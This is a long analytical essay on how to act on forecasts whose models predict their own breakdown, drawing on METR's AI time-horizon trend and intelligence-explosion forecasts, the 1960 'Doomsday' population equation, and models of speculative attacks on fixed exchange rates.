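# Acting on forecasts whose own models predict they will stop working

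## What it means for a model to predict its own failure

Some forecasting models predict an event that would end the conditions the models depend on. An equation for population growth may reach infinity on a particular date. A trend in AI progress, fitted to data from when humans did the research, may predict a date when AI does it. Forecasters, companies and governments that rely on such a model need to know how far they can trust it before that date, and whether it gives them a reason to act.

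In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a trend of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The paper introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI model completes half the time. METR tested 11 leading AI models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. It calculated that if the trend continued, AI models would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. But an appendix lists the automation of AI research among the developments that could change the trend. METR thought substantial automation was likely once time horizons reached "tens of hours", and expected progress to speed up from then on.

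At a doubling time of seven months, the time horizon takes about 21 months to grow from 20 hours to 167 hours. The last 21 months or so of the forecast therefore fall in a period when METR already expected the trend to have changed. The trend has turned out steeper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, and that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

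### Regimes and successor models

Here, a model is any rule that turns data and assumptions into a forecast. It can be a straight line on a chart or a simulation with dozens of parameters. A regime is a period in which the same process, with roughly the same parameters, generates the data. In METR's example, the process is human researchers using growing amounts of computing power to build better AI systems. A regime change, which statisticians call a structural break, is a change in the process large enough that a model fitted to earlier data no longer forecasts well.

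Forecasters need a successor model for the period after a regime change. They usually want it before the change happens, when they have no data to fit it to, so its parameters have to come from theory, analogy with earlier changes, or somebody's judgement.

This often leaves the parties in deep uncertainty, where they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records. More data from the present regime may not settle such a disagreement, because part of it is about what happens in the next regime.

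### Three ways a model can predict its own end

The clearest case is a model whose output becomes infinite on some date, called a finite-time singularity. The model must fail before then. A 1960 equation for world population reached infinity on 13 November 2026. No real population can do that, so some other process had to take over first. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites this equation as an ancestor of current models of AI growth. An infinity can also come from the measuring scale, even when the abilities being measured are finite. METR's paper points out that an AI able to do every task that human experts can do, at the required success rate, would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it.

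In other models, the output contradicts an input that the model treats as constant. METR's trend assumes that humans do the research, but it predicts AI models that can do it for them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives an even clearer example. It estimates when AI will reach Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. One of its extrapolations tracks AI's effect on researchers' self-reported productivity. Another tracks how much AI carries out research tasks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Neither includes any speed-up from automation, yet they predict SAR in mid-2028 and late 2027, respectively.

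When a forecast contradicts one of its model's own assumptions, the failure is easier to miss than when the forecast goes to infinity. The line continues smoothly past the point where the assumption fails, and the later values look as reasonable as the earlier ones.

Some modellers deal with the problem by including an explicit switch to a later regime. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes how the economist Robin Hanson fitted the past two million years of world output with three modes of exponential growth. The modes correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry, with output doubling every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. Hanson proposed that a fourth mode might begin during this century, but the only evidence about how fast it would be comes from the three earlier modes.

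Models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up AI research enough to change the pace of AI progress, also contain such switches. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, shows how much can depend on one parameter. In the AI Futures Project's model, one set of parameters required a gain of about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, for each doubling in the quality of that judgement. Substituting *TasteVal*'s estimate of 4.6 points raised the share of simulations in which better judgement alone sets off a runaway from 51% to 88%. The model worked in both versions, but the probability it gave for passing the switch depended on a guess about this parameter.

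All of these failures differ from the failure of a forecast because people react to it. Suppose a radio station predicts a long queue at a bridge, so drivers take another route and there is no queue. The prediction would have been right if the station hadn't broadcast it. The population equation, by contrast, reaches infinity on the same day whether or not anyone reads it.

A single forecast can be open to both kinds of failure, and it helps to distinguish them. Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR for 2027 on the assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for a pause in frontier AI development. If companies paused and SAR did not arrive, that would not be evidence against the extrapolations.

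### Does such a model refute itself?

A quick argument for ignoring all of these models is that they are wrong in any case, so their predictions are worthless. If a model is right, the event it predicts will happen, and if that event happens, the model is wrong.

Some people have reasoned in nearly this way, rejecting models of growth because they predict infinities. Sandberg reviews a 2007 economics paper in which an equation for the growth of knowledge is acceptable only if it never produces infinite knowledge in finite time. Together with a similar condition on the distant past, this left only plain exponential growth. In an exchange with Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil found infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any growth faster than a double exponential.

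The argument conflates two claims. Saying that one process generates the data at all times is contradictory if the process leads to its own end, but saying that it generates the data until a date T is not. Sandberg sees no reason why a model, particularly a very abstract one, must hold forever. A model with a finite-time singularity can fit present growth accurately and later stop applying.

The contradiction implies that the regime will not outlast T. Either the model holds until T, when the event ends the regime, or the model fails earlier. Logic alone does not determine which will happen. AI progress might stall well before AI can do the research, in which case the old trend would end without the predicted event ever happening.

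If the model does hold until T, its forecasts for earlier dates can be used like any others. In 2025, for example, someone could reasonably have used METR's trend line to estimate when AI models would manage two-hour tasks, since two hours is far below the level at which METR expected automation to matter.

Even before T, a forecast deserves less trust the closer it is to T. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation of AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about 17 months. Li and colleagues, using the same central estimates and the same first doubling, find that the underlying equation becomes infinite at 19 months, only about two months later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit and that researchers have validated them only against growth of a few percent a year.

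The old model gives no information about the time after T, and evidence that T is near can add little to what we know about the next regime. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of whether T is near from the question of what follows it. A METR assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research moved him strongly towards thinking that AI will soon fully automate AI research. It moved him only moderately towards thinking that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back later.

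Parameters estimated under the old regime may not hold in the new one either. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of how much progress extra research effort produces come from years when computing power was growing fast. If computing power grew slowly or not at all, they would expect extra effort to produce less progress.

### Why the predicted date is weak evidence

T is an output of the model, so the model's errors affect it, and it usually lies at the far end of the extrapolation, where those errors are largest. METR's 80% interval for one-month AI is about two years wide, but it covers only noise in the data and choices of method. METR attributes most of its uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work. Errors in the slope shift the date most. METR calculates that if every measured time horizon were twice too high,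 the one-month date would be 0.6 years later, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

Even a perfectly specified model may give only a vague date. Li and colleagues study a version of the AI feedback loop in which improvements arrive at random, and arrive faster as AI gets better. Even if a forecaster knows every parameter of this process, the uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks relative to that time. If it is a third of the wait when the singularity is ten months off, it is still a third when the singularity is ten days off. Adding a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it removes T altogether, because the model then never reaches infinity, however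 short the delay, though growth remains extremely fast. Li and colleagues present these as results about a model and do not treat their numbers as forecasts of AI, but any real laboratory surely has some such delay.

A model can also fail early because progress is faster than it predicted. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive parameters gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by at least 1.7 by November. Lifland and colleagues then estimated, from METR's assessment, that AI was already multiplying the pace of progress at Anthropic by 1.7. A forecaster who had treated the model's date for SAR as the earliest time to worry would have been wrong within three months.

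### Putting a number on model failure

A formula from a paper on physics experiments helps here. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Safety reports put that chance extremely low. The three authors pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster *given that the report's argument is sound*, while the public wants to know the probability of disaster. The two are related by

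P(X) = P(X | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(X | model unsound) × P(model unsound)

where X is the event in question. In their own illustration, a report finds a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability comes out at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

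For example, a forecaster is 80% confident in a model that gives a 1% chance that a regime will end within the next year. If the model is wrong, the forecaster thinks the chance is about 30%. The overall chance is then 80% × 1% plus 20% × 30%, or 0.8% + 6% = 6.8%. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

This changes where the forecaster's effort should go. Improving the model until its own figure falls from 1% to 0.1% only reduces the total from 6.8% to 6.1%, while changing the rough guess from 30% to 15% reduces it to 3.8%. Yet modellers usually publish the 1%, and often nobody has written down the 30%.

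Ord and colleagues thought their formula mattered mainly for tiny probabilities, since a small chance of error makes little difference to an estimate of 10%. That is true when the argument is very unlikely to be wrong. But one in a thousand is too low a chance of failure for an extrapolated trend in AI progress, and if the chance is one in five, the correction matters at ordinary probabilities too. It can also lower a high estimate. If the model gives the event a 95% probability and the other figures stay the same, the overall probability falls to 82%.

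Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to get accurate values for the case where the model is unsound, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how one reads a risk estimate. Under deep uncertainty, it may be more honest to give a range. In the example, if the parties can't agree on anything about what happens when the model is wrong, the answer could be anywhere from 0.8% to 20.8%.

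They also suggest narrowing the range by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. Agreement between methods helps only to the extent that the methods are independent. Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations cluster between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but one is a simplified version of their main model, and several draw on data from the same company.

A model that predicts its own end accounts only for the one failure that its equations can express. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed, since that would need a further argument from outside. Two historical calculations were wrong because of omissions that could not be detected from the calculations themselves. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, when nobody knew that radioactive decay was supplying extra heat.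 The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7.

### Vinge's singularity and the singularities of physics

The best-known statement about models that expire comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, which would greatly speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence. He called this event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he had only analogies for what would come a month or two later. A variant of the text, *Technological Singularity*, reads "our old models", which leaves more room for successor models. Some AI researchers still think in Vinge's terms.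 One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called an intelligence explosion "an event horizon".

Vinge nevertheless wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He was using a trend to date the point at which trends stop being useful, which is consistent as long as the trend holds until then. He added that if people failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, improvement in hardware would level off in the early 2000s and the singularity would never come.

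The word "singularity" suggests a comparison with physics, where an infinity in the equations usually means a theory has reached its limit. Sandberg gives the example of gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, and physicists take these to mark where the theories stop applying, but still use the theories elsewhere. The astrophysicist Hut (2017) goes further in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, arguing that a singularity is only a hint that new knowledge is near and that predictions of a technological singularity are simply wrong.

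Sandberg's two main examples, however, support different conclusions. In the first model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus like planets, which implied that they would crash into it in far less than a second. Real atoms last, so that model was wrong from the start. General relativity predicts a point of infinite density at the centre of a black hole. Physicists do not believe the point exists, but they still use the theory outside it with great success. The infinities in the two theories look much the same, so only the fit to observations can distinguish a useless theory from a good one with a limit. Sandberg proposes the same test for growth models, whose plausibility he says depends more on how well they fit the past and present than on how they might break down in the future.

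Hut's warning also applies to fewer cases than he suggests. His example from technology is Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, but an exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date. Someone who waits for an infinity to show that a model has reached its limit will therefore get no warning from a trend like METR's.

### Three decisions

If a forecaster publishes only the date from such a model, readers may mistake its weakest output for its main result. It is better to also state what would void the forecast. Vinge notes that the biologist Gunther Stent, who had forecast an end to progress, said in his book that the development of greater-than-human intelligence would be enough to break his projections. A forecaster can also give the chance that the model is wrong and the chance of the event if it is, two numbers from the formula that modellers tend to leave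 out.

A company that acts on the predicted date relies on weak evidence, but one that waits for data from the new regime may have too little lead time to decide on a measure and put it in place. To address this, a company can fix a trigger in advance, a measured value that starts a decision or an action when it is reached, as Anthropic has done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises Anthropic's threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it had already crossed it.

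A regulator has to write a rule that may still be in force after the regime has changed. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Much of that evidence exists only inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Davidson and Cotra discuss, Anthropic gave METR's staff unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A rule with a trigger therefore also has to specify who takes the measurement and who may see it.

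## The 1960 population equation that reached infinity in November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a five-page article in *Science*, fitted a curve to almost two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students. The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

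### From exponential growth to an infinity

Suppose a population of N people has a growth rate a, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. The number of people it adds each year is then

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. It doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date.

Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. Growth then levels off, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that humans might be different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect its members better and improve their living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise slowly with population:

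a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

and integrating gives

kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t)

where t₀ is a constant of integration. As t approaches t₀, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, which is possible only if N grows without limit. Solving for N:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

This is called hyperbolic growth, and t₀ is its finite-time singularity. *End of the world in 2026?* also shows how to calculate t₀ from the population at any single date. For a given a₀ and k, a larger population at that date means an earlier singularity.

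Any positive value of k makes the equation reach infinity in a finite time, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. When k = 1, for example, a doubling that takes 40 years is followed by doublings that take 20, 10 and 5 years, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into 80 years.

The curve may also be an approximation that breaks down near t₀. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the curve from a different growth equation by assuming that the feedback from population to growth is small. This assumption fails near t₀ because the population is so large.

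### The fit, and a doubling time that does not match

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted all three constants by least squares. They found t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The root-mean-square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7%. Because k is close to 1, the fitted population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀.

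The doubling time follows from the same equation. If τ is the number of years left until t₀, the population has doubled after Δ years when

K/(τ − Δ)^k = 2K/τ^k

so

Δ = (1 − 2^(−1/k))τ

This is the paper's equation 8 for a doubling of the population. With k = 0.990 it gives 0.503τ, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. The paper prints 0.445τ, which does not follow from its formula. For 1960, the printed figure gives a doubling time of 30 years and the formula gives 34. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) uses "about every 30 years", apparently from the printed version. The fitted K and k also imply an a₀ of about 4.3 × 10⁻¹², not the published 5.5 × 10⁻¹². The paper seems to treat k as exactly 1 when calculating a₀. Neither error affects t₀, which came directly from the fit.

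### How the forecast did

The table compares the equation with approximate United Nations estimates.

| Year | Population, equation | Population, UN | Annual growth, equation | Annual growth, UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 0.9% |

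The equation's prediction was about 12% too low for 1975 and 12% too high for 2000. For 2020, it was more than three times the actual population.

Several retrospectives describe the forecast as accurate until the early 1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed by Gibbs (2026) for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, puts the turning point at around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted date, the population was above the formula's figure. Both descriptions of the totals are reasonable, but the close match in those years is mostly a coincidence. The real population had been above the curve for decades, and the curve was catching up. When they met, the equation's growth rate was about twice the real one.

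bdnews24 (2026), in *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026*, reports that the equation beat most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. It did not beat all of them over a longer period. The United Nations' 1958 projections, which used separate assumptions about births and deaths, had a medium figure of about 6.3 billion for 2000. That was much closer than 6.9 billion, and governments already had it when the *Science* paper came out.

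### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

Von Foerster and colleagues saw that extrapolating towards a singularity might be a problem. They asked how reliable the curve would be beyond some time t* before t₀, but never gave a value for t*. They argued instead that the date was stable. They wrote that Charlemagne could have predicted t₀ to within 300 years from the population evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. They thought the error had fallen to about 10 years by 1960, since they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation.

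The authors measured these errors against their own estimate of t₀, which nobody had observed. The exercise therefore shows at most that earlier data would have given a similar curve, not that the curve will continue.

The 4% is also misleading because it is measured in years. According to the equation, the population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, from about 95 million to 2.8 billion. The equation has it doubling infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years, so measured in doublings, almost all of the forecast lay outside the data.

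Yakovenko later refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*. Population grew exponentially at first, then somewhat faster, and its growth became hyperbolic only around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If the dating is right, Charlemagne and Elizabeth I lived before hyperbolic growth began and could not have extrapolated it.

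The authors recognised that their equation could not be extended indefinitely into the past. Run backwards, it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They explained that the assumption of a communicating population loses its meaning in the remote past, but they could also have asked whether it might do so in the near future.

### What ended the regime

In the equation, the growth rate is births minus deaths, and it rises with population whatever the reason. This was a good description for a long time, as better technology and medicine kept more people alive. Then families began having fewer children. Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs. Not everyone chose freely. India pressured many people into sterilisation in the 1970s, and China limited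 most couples to one or two children for decades. But birth rates also fell in countries with no such policies. MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) puts the global birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level.

World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper's publication. The equation's growth rate, which never stops rising, overtook the real one in the mid-1970s, but its total didn't overtake the real population until about 1993 or 1994. Someone who watched the growth rate could have seen the change about twenty years before someone who watched the total. The total adds up all past growth, so it responds slowly when growth changes.

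This explains why researchers disagree about when the equation failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the divergence from hyperbolic growth to a few years after 1960, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) places it in the late 1970s. *Hominid evolution* (2010) found no clear deviation even fifty years after the 1960 paper, although the growth rate had been falling for about forty years by then, because it looked at total population and used a version of the curve with a later singularity.

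Forecasters can keep using a hyperbola for a long time by moving its date. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the singularity at 2052 ± 10 years, a range that does not overlap with the 1960 estimate of 2026.87 ± 5.50. Yakovenko's refit gives 2030. The original error of 5.5 years covered the scatter of the estimates around one curve, but not the uncertainty from the choice of data or curve.

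Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a sign of an abrupt transition to a new regime, not as a literal forecast of infinite population. They point out that growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before their singular date, and suggest that friction and the finite size of any real system smooth out the singularity well in advance. If so, the date comes near the end of the transition, and a forecaster who expects the old regime to last until then will predict the change decades too late. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a population peak in 2030, but still relies on a fitted curve. The UN's 2024 projections, which are based on births and deaths, put the peak in the 2080s.

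### Did the authors mean it?

The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. Cohen told Gibbs that it was von Foerster's birthday. The joke was possible because the fitted value, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but the paper's error bar is more than five years either way.

It is harder to say how seriously the authors took the rest. Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), published in *Science* to mark the anniversary, reviews the model's innovation, successes and eventual failure. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha replies that Birchenall overlooks how tongue-in-cheek the 1960 paper was. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, remembers that it was meant to show the hopelessness of a model that never changes and to persuade people to limit population growth before finite resources limited it.

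A report in *Time* that year, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, partly supports Rocha. It said that von Foerster "does not really believe" in the infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. But some readers took the forecast at face value. A New Zealand newspaper ran *Future Of The Human Race*, an article by the physicist Keay, under the words "Standing Room Only". Von Foerster did little to correct such readers. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) reports from the archives that when *Science* sent him a letter about the paper, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was a joke. MacEachern also notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never wrote about human population again.

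"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would feed the growing population for at least three more generations, because it had done so for over a hundred generations. That extrapolation has been fairly successful, and the paper does not read like a demonstration that extrapolation is hopeless. The equation was most likely meant both as a joke about the date and as a sincere warning about growth.

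Along with the warning, the authors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They considered the population level less important than finding a way to keep it constant. With people living longer, births would have to fall to match deaths, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. They listed suggestions from others, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, but did not say which they favoured. MacEachern asks whether they were thinking of birth control or of coercion.

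### What later growth models make of the infinity

The 1960 paper offered only a loose argument for why growth should rise with population. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In the simplest version, every person has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use the invention, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. The food supply limits population, so population rises as technology improves. The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, as in the 1960 equation with k = 1.

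Kremer also tested the mechanism without fitting a curve to world population. Rising seas cut several regions off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reached them. Kremer found the expected order, with Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The regions are few and differ in much besides size, but the comparison is at least a second line of evidence.

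In Kremer's account, population reaches infinity when the model omits the time population takes to adjust to new technology. When the model includes this delay, rapid technological advances raise incomes, and at high incomes people have fewer children. The feedback between population and technology then weakens, and population never becomes infinite. Kremer already knew in 1993 that growth had slowed, so his model explains the slowdown but did not predict it.

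*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Robin Hanson, 2000) describes economic growth as three exponentials, each faster than the last. Such a series can look like a hyperbola without reaching infinity. On this view, extending the smooth curve to a singular date is a mistake, though very fast growth may still lie ahead. World output doubled about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster again under industry. If a third jump were of similar size, it would cut the present doubling time to between 9 and 16 days.

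David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the hyperbola, added randomness, and fitted it to world economic output since 10,000 BCE. In the model's median case, output reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman does not believe this can literally happen. He takes the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable, and in a version that includes natural resource depletion, output can also collapse. Recent economic growth has been slower than the model predicts, which may mean that the period it describes has ended too.

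Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that if people are the source of new technology, slower population growth also cancelled the economic singularity. AI could bring it back by turning money directly into researchers. Models of AI takeoff use much the same mathematics.

### What a government could have concluded in 1960

A government that trusted the equation would have been right that growth could not continue in the same way until 2026. But it hardly needed the equation to know that growth had to end, because exponential growth has to end too. Even at a constant 2% a year, the 3 billion people of 1960 would have reached one person per square metre of land in about 540 years. The government needed the equation only to conclude that this growth would end within decades, and that conclusion depended on an exponent fitted to 24 rough estimates.

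The government could not have learned from the equation how growth would end. Famine, war and smaller families were all consistent with it, and they call for very different policies. The equation also gave no estimate of how long this pattern of growth would last, only an upper limit of about 67 years.

The curve was a usable forecast for the next ten or twenty years, but conventional projections were available and also gave the numbers by age that a ministry planning schools would need. It would have been sensible to treat the paper as a reason to collect better data on births, because a change in growth would appear there first. Global figures depend on censuses that most countries hold only about once a decade, and a single year can mislead, as when the famine in China around 1960 briefly pushed world growth down.

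There was also a case for acting before the data came in. A fall in births takes decades to slow population growth fully, since the many children already born will have children of their own. The population did not fall below the equation's curve until the 1990s. This lead time favoured measures worthwhile even if the equation was wrong, such as access to contraception. MacEachern describes a letter sent to von Foerster in November 1960 by a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation "would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

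Compulsory limits on births needed a much stronger justification, which the predicted date could not provide. They would have seriously harmed people to prevent an outcome the model could not describe, at a time when the trend was about to turn. The equation still had some influence on public debate. According to bdnews24, it came up in a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 and in a US Supreme Court abortion case in 1971, by which time the growth rate had peaked.

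## Fixed exchange rates that investors expected to collapse

Nobody stood to make much money from knowing when world population growth would slow, but investors can make a great deal from knowing when a fixed exchange rate will end. If enough of them trade on that knowledge, their trades end the fixed rate. Economists who study these collapses have therefore had to build forecasts that account for how people act when they believe the forecasts.

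### The Mexican peso before August 1976

A government that fixes its exchange rate promises to exchange its currency for another at a set price. To keep the promise, its central bank holds reserves of foreign currency and sells them to anyone who asks. In April 1954, Mexico fixed the peso at 12.5 to the US dollar, or 8 cents per peso. It kept that rate until 31 August 1976, when it floated the peso, letting the market set the price. Within days, a peso was worth about 5 cents.

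For years before the peso was devalued, investors expected it to fall. In the forward market, two parties agree today on the price at which they will exchange currencies on a later date. Pesos bought this way cost fewer dollars than pesos for immediate delivery, a gap economists call a forward discount. Mexican bank deposits also paid more interest than American ones, which reflected the same expectation.

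The forward price may have been a sensible forecast, even though it was wrong in the same direction month after month and a standard statistical test would have found it biased. Suppose investors saw a 1% chance each month that the peso would fall from 8 cents to 5, a loss of 37.5%. Their expected loss would be 0.375% a month, so the one-month forward price would be 7.97 cents. This forecast would be 0.03 cents too low in every month without a devaluation. If the devaluation came in month 100, the average wait at those odds, the forecast for that month would be 2.97 cents too high, which would cancel the 99 earlier errors.

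Even if the investors had the odds right, there was a 55% chance that five years would pass without a devaluation. A researcher who studied only those five years would have concluded that the investors were too pessimistic. Forecasts that allow for a rare, large change look biased in any sample that ends before the change, which economists call the peso problem. Someone who predicted every month that the peso would stay at 8 cents would have been right for 22 years.

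The record before August 1976 is not enough to tell whether the investors correctly estimated a 1% monthly chance of devaluation, were too pessimistic, or wanted extra interest as compensation for the risk. If the chance had been 10% each month, the odds of five years without a devaluation would have been about 1 in 550, so a calm that long is strong evidence against a 10% estimate. But it hardly helps distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and it doesn't show how far the peso would fall or whether the risk was growing.

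A forecaster's record within one regime cannot show whether the forecaster is good at predicting the end of that regime. The same is true of AI forecasters scored on years when humans did the research. Earlier regimes are better evidence, though there are usually few of them. Calvo and Mendoza (1996) count five attempts to fix the Mexican peso between 1945 and the crisis of December 1994, each of which ended in a large devaluation. An investor in the early 1970s could already study the devaluations of 1948 and 1954.

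### Why the attack comes before the reserves run out

Investors in the peso did not know whether or when Mexico would devalue. In *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979), the economist Paul Krugman considered a fixed rate that everyone knows must end. He noted that in crises, reserves tend to decline gradually until investors suddenly buy all that is left, generally well before the gradual decline would have used them up.

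*Currency Crises* (Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues, 1999) traces the idea to Stephen Salant's work on schemes to stabilise commodity prices. An official board can sell a commodity from a stockpile at a fixed price without trouble as long as the market price would be lower without the board. Once the market price would be higher, speculators buy the whole stockpile. Krugman applied this reasoning to a central bank and its reserves.

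In his model, the government spends more than it raises in taxes and covers the difference by creating money. At the fixed rate, people do not want to hold the extra money, so they exchange it at the central bank for foreign currency. The central bank loses reserves as fast as the government creates money.

Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified the model in 1984 so that the date of the attack has an exact formula. Flood and Kramer (1996), in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*, restate it in five equations:

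M/P = a₀ − a₁i

i = i* + (ds/dt)/s

M = R + D

P = P*s

dD/dt = μ

In the first equation, people hold less money M, relative to prices P, when the interest rate i is higher. The second sets i equal to the foreign interest rate i* plus the rate at which people expect the domestic currency to lose value. The price of foreign currency is s, so a higher s means a weaker domestic currency. The third splits the money supply into the part backed by reserves R and the part the central bank has created by lending, D, mostly to the government. The fourth ties domestic prices to foreign prices P*, and in the last, D grows by μ each month.

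While s is fixed at s̄, prices and interest rates are constant, so the amount of money people want to hold is constant too. D rises by μ a month and R falls by the same amount.

To find the date of the attack, Flood and Garber used the shadow exchange rate, the rate that would hold if the currency floated now, with the reserves gone. Setting R to zero and solving gives

shadow rate = αμ/β² + D/β

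where α = a₁P* and β = P*(a₀ − a₁i*). The shadow rate rises steadily as the government creates money. The attack comes when it equals s̄, at

t* = R₀/μ − α/β

where R₀ is the initial level of reserves. The first term is the time the reserves would last without an attack. The second measures how far people cut their money holdings when they expect money to lose value. If α/β is six months, an expected loss of 1% a month makes them hold 6% less.

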